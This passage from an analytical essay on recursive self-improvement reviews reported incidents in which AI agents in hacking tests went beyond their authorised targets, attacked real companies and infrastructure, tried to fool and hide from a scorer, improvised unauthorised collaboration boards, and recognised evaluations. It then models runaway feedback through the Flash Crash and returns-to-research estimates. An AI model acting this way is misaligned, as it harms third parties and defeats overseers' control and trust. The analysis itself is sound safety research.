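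AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going out of scope as necessary for success. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report also acknowledges that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, that the two actions by its model, Sol, used the internet in ways the test instructions prohibited. If OpenAI is right, Sol broke a rule; otherwise, its failing was to do something that a sensible person would have known not to do.

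### Misconfigured or misaligned?

A defender of the tool view can explain all of this as bad configuration. An actor who fires a real gun after the props department tells him it is a dummy has not decided to shoot anyone, and people rightly blame the props department. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had instructions to attack what they found and assurance that none of it was real.

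Better configuration also seems to help a great deal. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily models break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. If configuration is the problem, the solution is to check that tasks are solvable, close the network and state the limits.

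This explains Anthropic's incidents better than the other two, but not completely. Believing that a target is simulated excuses a model only until it learns that the target is real. Opus 4.7 learned this in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic says that models that continued did so because they took the real system to be part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The research model stopped in a similar position. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three models in three different tests, and there are very few cases. Still, one model attacked a company it knew to be real and another left one alone, which suggests that configuration alone didn't determine what happened.

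The July attack fits the configuration reading less well because OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw. They discussed this rule at length, then put enormous effort into getting round it. Their mistake about the scorer doesn't excuse them either, because they thought it would punish cheating and tried to hide what they had done.

Impossible tasks were an important cause, but AISI found that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Five other models had the same open internet access and did nothing wrong, although they may just have been less capable of such attacks.

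OpenAI thinks much of this behaviour came from training. In one practice task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that it showed a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and received its reward. Rewards like this make similar behaviour more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. OpenAI also thinks that practice with an official collaboration tool carried over into improvised collaboration that nobody had authorised.

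OpenAI's technical account calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. "Misaligned" here means only that a system's behaviour departs from what people wanted, not that the system had a secret ambition. A misconfigured test can therefore expose a misaligned model, as seems to have happened in July.

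The objector could reply that training is configuration too, since people chose the rewards. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "the behaviour comes from the operator". The claim was originally a reason to expect a system to do only what somebody wants. If it now means that some human decision lies behind everything the system does, it no longer supports that expectation, because the same is true of every industrial accident. The operator of an agent is also often not the company that trained it. AISI, for example, had no part in deciding what Anthropic or OpenAI rewarded.

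The evidence calls for some caution. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer that question after such incidents. For now, OpenAI is the only source for the explanation from training. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, which makes it hard to believe that the attack was a publicity stunt, a suspicion Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators.

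The cases also don't show how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. They come from hacking tests, often with hard or impossible tasks and always with some safeguards off, which is very different from the situation an office worker's coding agent faces. But automated AI research would not much resemble ordinary use either. A long, difficult research task with a score at the end is more like ExploitGym than like answering a customer's email. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often run without the safeguards it applies to products, and AISI now lists capable agents in internal research settings as a source of risk in their own right.

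Premise 2 therefore holds for the agents' goals in these cases, but not for their methods. The agents were all trying to pass a test that people had set them, or at least to be scored as passing. Their operators had not chosen the methods they used, and had sometimes forbidden them.

### Do newer models keep to their limits?

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its alignment training. It released GPT-6 Astra in September. In a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement was smaller on more everyday work, according to Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal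 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in AISI's tests, Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the task made the scope explicit. These included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the victim will later install. According to the news site Forkast, Astra succeeded in such attacks and created fake identities in the process, as Mythos 5 had done on the live internet in July.

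OpenAI's 0% and AISI's findings can both be right. OpenAI designed its test around the July attack and presumably trained Astra with that failure in mind, so the 0% may show only that Astra avoids that kind of overreach. Forkast also reports that in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its results.

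### Did any system try to improve itself?

Breaking rules to pass a hacking test is quite different from setting out to build a better AI, and the incidents support the objector on this point. METR looked at the assignments given out by a key coordinator of the agents' cheating projects in July and sorted them into six kinds of work. Most of the assignments were about fooling the scorer, and improving a model was not among the six. Anthropic found that none of its models had tried to copy itself out of the test environment, and AISI traces its agents' actions to the challenge they were trying to solve. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI's description of what they did there includes no attempt to alter a model or its training. None of these cases is therefore an example of the most literal kind of accident, in which a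 system starts improving itself when nobody gave it that task.

In May, while OpenAI's research model was still in training, agents improvised a message board and found a way onto the internet. In early July, OpenAI shut down the system they were using and replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the old messages. Within days, agents running on the finished research model had built a new board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the model's training had overlapped with the period when the first board was available, and that training had reinforced this kind of improvised collaboration. What earlier agents did without permission therefore helped make the later model more inclined to collude. It did not make the model better at AI research, and there is no sign that any person or agent planned it.

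## Can a self-reinforcing gain arise without anyone intending it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their own methods, but neither they nor anyone at OpenAI was trying to start an intelligence explosion. The third premise of the tool objection is that a runaway process needs either an agent of its own behind it or someone who intends it, which would rule out an explosion in this case. The premise covers every kind of runaway process, so one clear counterexample from outside AI would refute it.

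Runaway processes usually involve positive feedback, in which part of a process's output returns as input and increases its later output. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, which the amplifier makes louder and sends back through the loudspeaker to the microphone. If the sound gets louder on each trip around this loop, a faint hum becomes a howl within a second or two, even though the equipment has no goals and the person who set it up didn't intend the howl.

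A defender of premise 3 could reply that this case is too simple, because a loudspeaker has none of the goals and decisions involved in AI research. Financial markets are a closer match, since they contain many programs pursuing goals that people gave them. In 2010, some of those programs helped cause a crash by reacting to one another's trades.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the trigger to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows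 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

The company gave the job to a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute. The rule took no account of the price or of how long the sale took. It makes some sense if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, picks out the loop that followed from the regulators' account:

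1. The program sold contracts, and the likely buyers of the first batch included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell extremely quickly.
2. As a group, these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They had built up about 3,300, so between 2:41 and 2:44 their computers sold about 2,000 of them.
3. The same computers were also buying and reselling all the while. To get rid of 2,000 contracts on balance, they traded nearly 140,000, about a third of the market's entire volume.
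4. The fund's program registered the higher volume and sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

The loop needed more than one program. The 9% rule and the fast reselling were each harmless alone, but together they could reinforce each other, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the fund's program sells an extra 1,000 contracts. If the buyers keep them, trading volume rises by 1,000, and the program's target for the next minute rises by 90. Those 90 sales raise the following target by about 8, and the effect soon disappears. But if the contracts are resold so quickly that each changes hands 21 times within the minute, the same 1,000 contracts produce 21,000 trades. That raises the next target by 1,890 and the one after that by almost 3,600.

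By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculate that the E-mini's price fell 5.1% in those 13 minutes. Trading volume over the whole episode ran at nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the lowest point, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Then the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the contract rose 6.4%. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

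A crash was not part of the fund company's goal and presumably cost it money. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a mixture of human traders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, but only 20 minutes in May 2010. The goal was much the same both times, but the method and the state of the market had changed.

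The high-frequency traders' computers did nothing unusual either. In a later version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the pattern of these firms' trading did not change when prices fell. The firms had traded the same way for the previous three days without incident, but on the fourth day this trading contributed to a crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He also pointed to bad economic news from Europe, which had made traders nervous all day.

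Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed to the crash. Nanex, a market data firm, argues that the program never submitted orders that would have executed immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. This disagreement does not support the idea that someone planned the crash.

So premise 3 is false as stated. A weaker version, which says only that a runaway process needs somebody who intends *something*, would not rule out accidents, because the fund company intended to sell but did not intend to cause a crash.

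### How AI research differs from a market

The Flash Crash shows that feedback can run away without anyone intending it, but it is a poor model of how that would happen in AI research, most obviously because it was so much faster. The crash took minutes because no step in the loop had to wait for a person, while a new AI model takes months to train and test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a mathematical model of the process, assumes a delay of half a year between an improvement in AI's research ability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Burtsev considers this figure plausible but did not measure it.

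A large training run also costs far more than an order placed by the fund's program. The program could place another order for almost nothing and without anyone's approval, but a training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and somebody has to approve the budget. Smaller changes to a model's software or instructions cost less, so a loop that relied on those changes would face fewer such barriers.

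A market also tends to correct itself, because falling prices eventually attract buyers who think shares are cheap. AI progress has no similar tendency to reverse. In Burtsev's model, self-reinforcing improvement can end when further progress becomes too difficult, but the abilities already gained remain. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, the automatic five-second pause led to the market's recovery by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. AI research has no automatic pause that covers every company, though people might still be able to stop it themselves.

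An unintended runaway is much less likely in AI research than in a market run by computers, mainly because AI research involves more human decisions. Once the fund company had started its program, it could keep selling without another human decision. Between one AI model and the next, staff decide which experiments to run, which results to believe, who gets the chips, and whether the new model is good enough to use. A person could refuse at any of these points.

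A runaway process is still possible when people make every decision in it. In a bank run, every withdrawal is a human decision. Depositors hear that others are taking out their money, conclude that the bank may fail, and take out their own, which makes the bank more likely to fail. They may have days to think, they can see what is happening, and most of them would prefer the bank to survive. Each depositor can refuse to withdraw, but one refusal achieves very little. Whether human decisions prevent a runaway therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make a decision about the whole process.

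### Improvement without a self

To drive an intelligence explosion, feedback would have to produce better AI research, which is harder to produce than noise or a falling price. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes how feedback could do this without any self-improving agent. He thinks an intelligence explosion does not require the single machine that risk researchers had often imagined, which rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent.

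Eric Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A service is a task performed for a client, such as translating a document. It has a definite input and output, and it ends when the output is ready. A superb translation system might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would not need a plan to change the world.

AI research also consists of tasks like this. People design training methods, build tests, search for better model designs and develop chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. Drexler reasons that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can eventually take over all the tasks in AI research.

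Suppose an AI company uses three services. One writes practice problems for training, another tests changes to the training program, and the third looks for weaknesses in finished models. Each does its job and stops. The company uses the practice problems and the improved training program to build the next model, which then runs all three services. The next practice problems are harder and better chosen, so the model after that improves too. No system has modified itself or tried to, and the recursive improvement is, in Drexler's words, "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

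People pursue goals throughout this process, but each goal concerns a particular piece of work. One researcher wants better practice problems and another wants a program that crashes less often. The acceleration would come from the way their results combine, and it could happen without anyone aiming for it.

Drexler thinks his model is mostly good news. A self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would offer little extra value, so companies could get superintelligent services without building such an agent. People would decide how much computing power to allocate to basic research, and could test each product before using it. But he complains that the assumption that an intelligence explosion must wait for a self-improving agent "has encouraged skepticism and complacency". Premise 3 makes almost the same mistake. If he is right, keeping AI systems as tools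 would make an explosion easier to control but would not rule it out.

Drexler's report argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value, and companies have built more agents than one might expect from that argument. But he did expect agents that perform particular tasks, and a coding agent that works on one job overnight fits that description fairly well. His confidence in boundaries looks less justified, because the agents in the July attack also had a bounded task and went beyond it.

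The loop doesn't need to be fully automated either. Drexler expected people would have to supply the fundamental new ideas for some time, while AI greatly sped up the work of building and testing them. A loop that includes people can still reinforce itself, although they may limit its speed.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is and suspects that the phrase hides a difficulty. Any automated loop needs a signal that can replace human judgement about what counts as better. Mathematics and programming provide one in the form of checkable answers, and Salvaggio credits training on these with much of the recent progress in those fields. But a system that gets better at tasks with checkable answers does not necessarily get better at the rest of research.

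Salvaggio also thinks a closed loop would run short of variety. A thousand agents running on one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces "a wall of horrid sound". As evidence, he cites an experiment in which agents built and ran studies of real research questions but did not change their approach when it was clearly failing.

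The comparison is good, but it supports only part of his case. A howl is self-reinforcing, but it reinforces something useless. So feedback can grow without an agent, but it needs some form of selection to grow in a useful direction. In AI research, that selection comes from tests and from the people who decide which results to trust. If the tests are poor, the loop may produce models that only get better at passing them. This is a serious reason to doubt that a closed loop would accelerate research, but not a reason to think that a working loop would need a will of its own.

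The self-improvement loop that companies are building is not closed. Burtsev treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computers and testing procedures as well as AI models. On that view, the nearest thing to a "self" is an AI company, or even the whole industry, and it keeps taking in new data and ideas from outside the models.

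A more sweeping argument is that a catastrophe doesn't require the AI to have any agency. A system might be extraordinarily good at hacking or persuasion without making any plans, and people could supply them. For example, the strategy behind Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, came entirely from the people who deployed it. By this reasoning, a group of people could do terrible damage with a very capable tool, perhaps years before anyone built an AI system with goals of its own.

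This is a good reason not to feel safe just because AI systems are tools. But it doesn't count against premise 3, because someone intends the harm. The Flash Crash is stronger evidence against the objection, because people supplied all the goals and none of those goals was to cause a crash.

### What each kind of accident would take

The most literal kind of accident, in which a system starts improving itself unasked, would require the most conditions. The system would have to adopt the aim of building better AI without anyone assigning it. It would need code, data, and enough chips to train or at least modify a capable model. The successor would then have to be better at AI research and able to continue the process, all without anyone noticing or interfering. If each round involved training a leading model from scratch, the system would have to keep this up for months at a time.

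The objector is right that this kind of accident needs an agent with a goal that nobody gave it. It would also need access, which is less far-fetched than it once seemed, because the agents in the July attack reached part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. There is no sign that they had the necessary goal.

A system that oversteps its instructions while doing AI research would already meet many of these requirements, because its operator would have given it the aim, the code and the chips. For example, an agent assigned to fix a fault in a training program might also change how the next model earns rewards, because this raises the score the agent is working towards. If staff see the higher score and adopt the new model, it could turn out to be slightly better at research and slightly more inclined to make such changes. An explosion would require this to happen over many rounds.

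An unintended self-reinforcing gain would also require the unauthorised changes to bring real improvements, which is harder than it sounds. In the July attack, the agents exceeded their permissions to get a score without doing the task. Learning to fool tests in this way doesn't make a model better at research, and a company that builds on false results will waste computing power. So overstepping could stall the loop as easily as drive it, unless the tests were good enough that a model could score well only by making real progress.

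If people deliberately automate research and misjudge the consequences, a self-reinforcing gain can arise without any system disobeying anyone. This can happen if the company automates more and more of its research, each new model adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away, the people in charge expect a smaller effect than they get, and they find out too late to change course. Apart from the second condition, which is about AI, these are ordinary failures of forecasting, like the fund company's failure to foresee what a rule based on volume would do in a volatile market.

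Burtsev's model suggests why this mistake would be easy to make. When a research system first becomes self-amplifying, the extra acceleration starts from zero and grows, so at first it looks like ordinary fast progress. More staff and more chips can also speed up progress without any self-amplification. A company that watched only how quickly its models were improving could therefore miss self-amplification or see it where there was none.

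Competition could cause an intelligence explosion even if every company correctly predicted it and would have preferred a slower pace. The companies would be in the same position as depositors in a bank run. This could happen only if they cannot trust one another to slow down, no authority makes them slow down, and the effects of automation are strong enough to produce runaway progress.

### When no company's own loop is strong enough

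Burtsev shows that this last condition can be met even if no single company has a runaway loop of its own.

His model uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. An improvement in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The reproduction number is the first effect divided by the second. An improvement's effect grows over successive rounds if the number is above one and fades if it is below one.

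A company also benefits from improvements made elsewhere. Burtsev's examples include exchanging scientific information, reusing software, hiring from the same pool of people and using the same models and tools. So he replaces the single number with a table that records how strongly each organisation's improvements feed back into its own research and everyone else's.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in each round, an improvement at either of two companies, A and B, leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.5 times as much at the other. Company A makes one extra unit of improvement.

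| Round | A, if the companies share nothing | A, with sharing | B, with sharing | Total, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

If the companies share nothing, the improvement almost disappears after four rounds. With sharing, the total grows by 10% every round, because part of what A gives to B comes back to A and adds to what is already there. The reproduction number of the whole network is the largest growth factor of the table, here 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Burtsev proves, in a version of the model without delays, that for any number of organisations, the network's reproduction number can be above one even when each organisation's own number is below one.

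The Flash Crash had the same structure on a smaller scale, since the effect of the fund's selling rule would have faded if other traders had not multiplied it. Good intentions may not be enough, because each company could correctly find that its own research loop was fading, and tell the public so, while the industry as a whole was accelerating. Detecting this would require measuring how much improvement passes between companies, which no single company is well placed to do.

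Burtsev tests the effect of sharing by running the model in three hypothetical settings and timing how long AI takes to get from general intelligence to superintelligence, which he represents as two fixed points on a scale of ability. Secretive laboratories with strong loops of their own take about 6.1 years. An open network takes about 2.8 years, even though each organisation's own gain is below one and research effort is a fifth below the reference level. A global competition reaches general intelligence first because its research effort is a fifth above the reference level, but it then takes longer than the open network, about 4.5 years, because its exchange is weaker and slower.

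As Burtsev emphasises, these durations come from invented inputs, and nobody has measured how strongly one company's improvements help another. Competition could also weaken the exchange on which Burtsev's result depends, because rivals have good reasons to keep their best methods secret. Most participants in Field's study expected more advanced models to stay in-house. A race might therefore increase effort while reducing sharing. Still, some exchange would survive even among companies trying to prevent it, because employees change jobs and researchers publish.

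### Intending the loop and intending its speed

A simpler reply is that nothing the companies announce in advance can be an accident. OpenAI has published its goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an online essay from early 2026, calls AI agents that build their own successors "an explicit and public milestone on the roadmap of every frontier AI lab". That would include Google and Anthropic.

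The essay gives dates only for OpenAI, which then expected to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. Anthropic is more guarded and says full autonomy in this work is not inevitable.

These statements show that OpenAI, at least, intends to build the loop, but they give much less information about how fast anyone intends it to run. The essay describes a wide range of possible speeds. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research improves AI efficiency by around 400% a year. Automated researchers might raise this only to 480%, or they might double it to 800%. If the gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000%. The essay describes this last case as unlikely, and adds that there may be no new gains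 to find, in which case automation would only bring the same gains sooner.

The figures are illustrations, and the essay gives no probabilities for them. But a company facing a range like this has chosen to automate its research without choosing the resulting speed. It could make the speed partly its choice by limiting how many chips its automated researchers may use. Announcing a date for an automated researcher does not set such a limit.

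People often use the word "accident" this way. A driver who takes an icy bend too fast means to drive fast but does not mean to skid. The skid is an accident in the sense that the driver did not intend it. But if a passenger has been warning about the ice for several miles, "reckless" is a better description of the driver.

AI companies have had that kind of warning, some of it from their own staff. An explosion that results from misjudgement or competition is therefore better called "unintended" than "accidental", because "accidental" suggests that nobody is to blame. Neither word would fit if a company wanted the fastest possible acceleration and achieved it.

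The difference between the loop and its speed also explains why premise 3 seems more convincing than it is. AI research can't automate itself unless people build the systems, pay for the chips and assign the work, and people are doing this intentionally. But the loop's speed also depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next and how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and deciding to build the loop doesn't determine either.

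## When does a feedback loop run away, and when does it fade?

Whether a feedback loop in AI research runs away depends on how its gains compare with the growing difficulty of further progress. Economists often express this balance as a single number called the returns to research, or r.

### The growth condition

Let E be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the software it has produced. If A doubles, a company can get twice as much AI labour from the same chips. The number of times A doubles when E doubles is r, so A = E^r in suitable units. An online post, *the ai explosion might never happen*, uses this definition and distinguishes a "software singularity", which happens if r is above one, from a "software fizzle", in which each doubling is slower than the last.

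Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and r is 0.7. Each time the company doubles A, it has to multiply E by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, so each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much research as the one before. But the company also has twice as much AI labour after each doubling, so the next one takes about 2.7/2 = 1.35 times as long.

The same reasoning works for any value of r. From one doubling to the next, the research needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the AI workforce grows by a factor of two. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 1, both grow by a factor of two, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.2, the research needed grows by a factor of only 1.78, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before.

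| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Tenth | 87 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Doublings in the first four years | 4.5 | 8 | almost 18 |

With r at 1.2, the waiting times (6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + … months) add up to about 55 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years. With r at 0.7, progress keeps slowing down but never stops. Even this fading loop makes efficiency about 22 times higher after four years, though that is far less than the 200,000-fold gain with r at 1.2.

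(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in an equation that relates the rate of improvement to A. That exponent equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, so the two numbers pass one together.)

When r is below one, machines can keep designing better machines without an explosion, contrary to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. A blog post from Princeton's CITP gives an extreme example in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Smarter machines always improve faster in this example, but growth is only slightly faster than linear. Diminishing returns of this general kind also occur in computer chess, and the post describes them as very plausible for machine design.

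### Why a real series ends

The total of 55 months includes infinitely many doublings, nearly all of them impossibly short. Ord points out that improvements in AI arrive in rounds. In each round, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In AI research, it can be months. A howling microphone also works in rounds. If it is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume climbs in steps of that length.

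Ord proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity by a particular date only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. In the r = 1.2 case, the seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a company needs to train a leading model, and the 17th takes less than one month. To keep to this schedule, the company would have to get several doublings out of each training run or find quicker ways to improve its systems.

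One quicker way to improve an AI system is to redesign the software around its model, which an AI might do in seconds. But Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero.

If the generation time reaches a minimum and each round still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. Ord considers this quite plausible. An explosion would then start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, continue at a much faster but steady rate, and level off as ability approached some limit. That limit could come from the chips, from the best that neural networks can do, or from a shortage of training data on some subjects, so it could be lower than the greatest intelligence physically possible.

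Burtsev's model includes a limit of this kind. Research gets harder as AI approaches a frontier, which is the most that current methods can achieve. Suppose the reproduction number starts at 2, improvements keep helping later research as much as they did at the start, and difficulty rises as in his reference case. The number falls to 1 when AI is halfway to the frontier and to 0.4 when it is 80% of the way there. The system therefore runs away for a while and then fades, even if nobody intervenes. A major scientific advance could move the frontier further away and extend the runaway phase.

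Delay also limits how fast a feedback loop can run away. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most about 20% every six months. More staff or chips could bring growth closer to that maximum, but only a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number could raise the maximum.

Even so, eighteen doublings in four years would be an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, even if the 19th never came.

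### How large is r?

Fully automated AI research does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its r. Economists estimate it from the past, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast companies have added research staff and chips. If both have grown steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Staff numbers and the supply of chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. This puts r at about one, the boundary between running away and fading.

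But estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. The table shows the ones that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The last column gives the r that each would imply if research inputs tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training at the size of leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
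| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

At the bottom of this range, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before, and at the top it would take about 30% less time. The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of the work. Developers also publish little about how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, so it is hard to tell how much recent progress came from better software and how much from more chips.

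Research inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and the same progress would imply a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their estimate because they do not know how much companies spend on running these systems.

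Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single number cannot describe the process. Most earlier models count research labour in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress:

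- **Efficiency** is how much research AI systems can do with a given number of chips, on tasks they can already perform.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI systems can perform at all.

With efficiency gains alone, a company would have ever more AI workers for the same tasks, and the tasks AI couldn't do would limit overall progress. Capability gains would let AI do more kinds of work, but without efficiency gains the company would have to spread the same AI workforce more thinly. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and an explosion therefore requires both returns to be above one.

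Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both central estimates are above one, though the efficiency estimate is only slightly above. The capability estimate combines METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long.

Tadepalli then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws, but this is not good evidence that the odds are even. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

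Some economists are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find even when r is 1.2, with each doubling taking 78% more research than the last, but the loop still runs away because the AI workforce grows faster than that.

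Past estimates could also mislead because they are based on human researchers. People working at the same time often duplicate some of each other's work, and copies of one AI model may do so more. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that loss and repetition will increase as companies put more computing power and agents on a problem. If so, doubling the number of AI researchers would add less research than doubling the number of human researchers has, and automation would lower the effective r.

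### The part that people still do

The formula for doubling times assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, they limit how fast the research can go overall, as Branwen argued about human checks.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days are work only people can do, such as deciding which results to trust. If AI makes the other 90 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days. The project then takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Even if the AI part took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

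In general, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s), where h is the share of the work that stays at human speed and s is the speed-up of the rest. This formula makes precise the argument that human operators hold the process back, which is strong as long as h stays the same. In the example, people account for 92% of the remaining time, so making the AI even faster would save at most the other 8%.

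But if AI takes over more of the human part, the limit rises. With 1% of the work left at human speed, the limit is a 100-fold speedup. A loop that includes people can therefore keep accelerating if their share keeps shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all research tasks, but an explosion is still possible because the human share falls towards zero fast enough.

The limit is also less strict if other work can partly replace the human work. A company that lacks enough experienced researchers to choose the best experiment might run fifty experiments and keep the one that worked. Tadepalli's calibration assumes a moderate amount of this substitution. If people had to do 10% of the tasks and AI labour were unlimited, research could run at up to about 370 times the human-only level under his formula. This ceiling depends heavily on how well tasks can replace one another. Halving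 the parameter that measures this, from 0.61 to about 0.3, lowers the ceiling to roughly 27, and if tasks cannot replace one another at all, it returns to 10.

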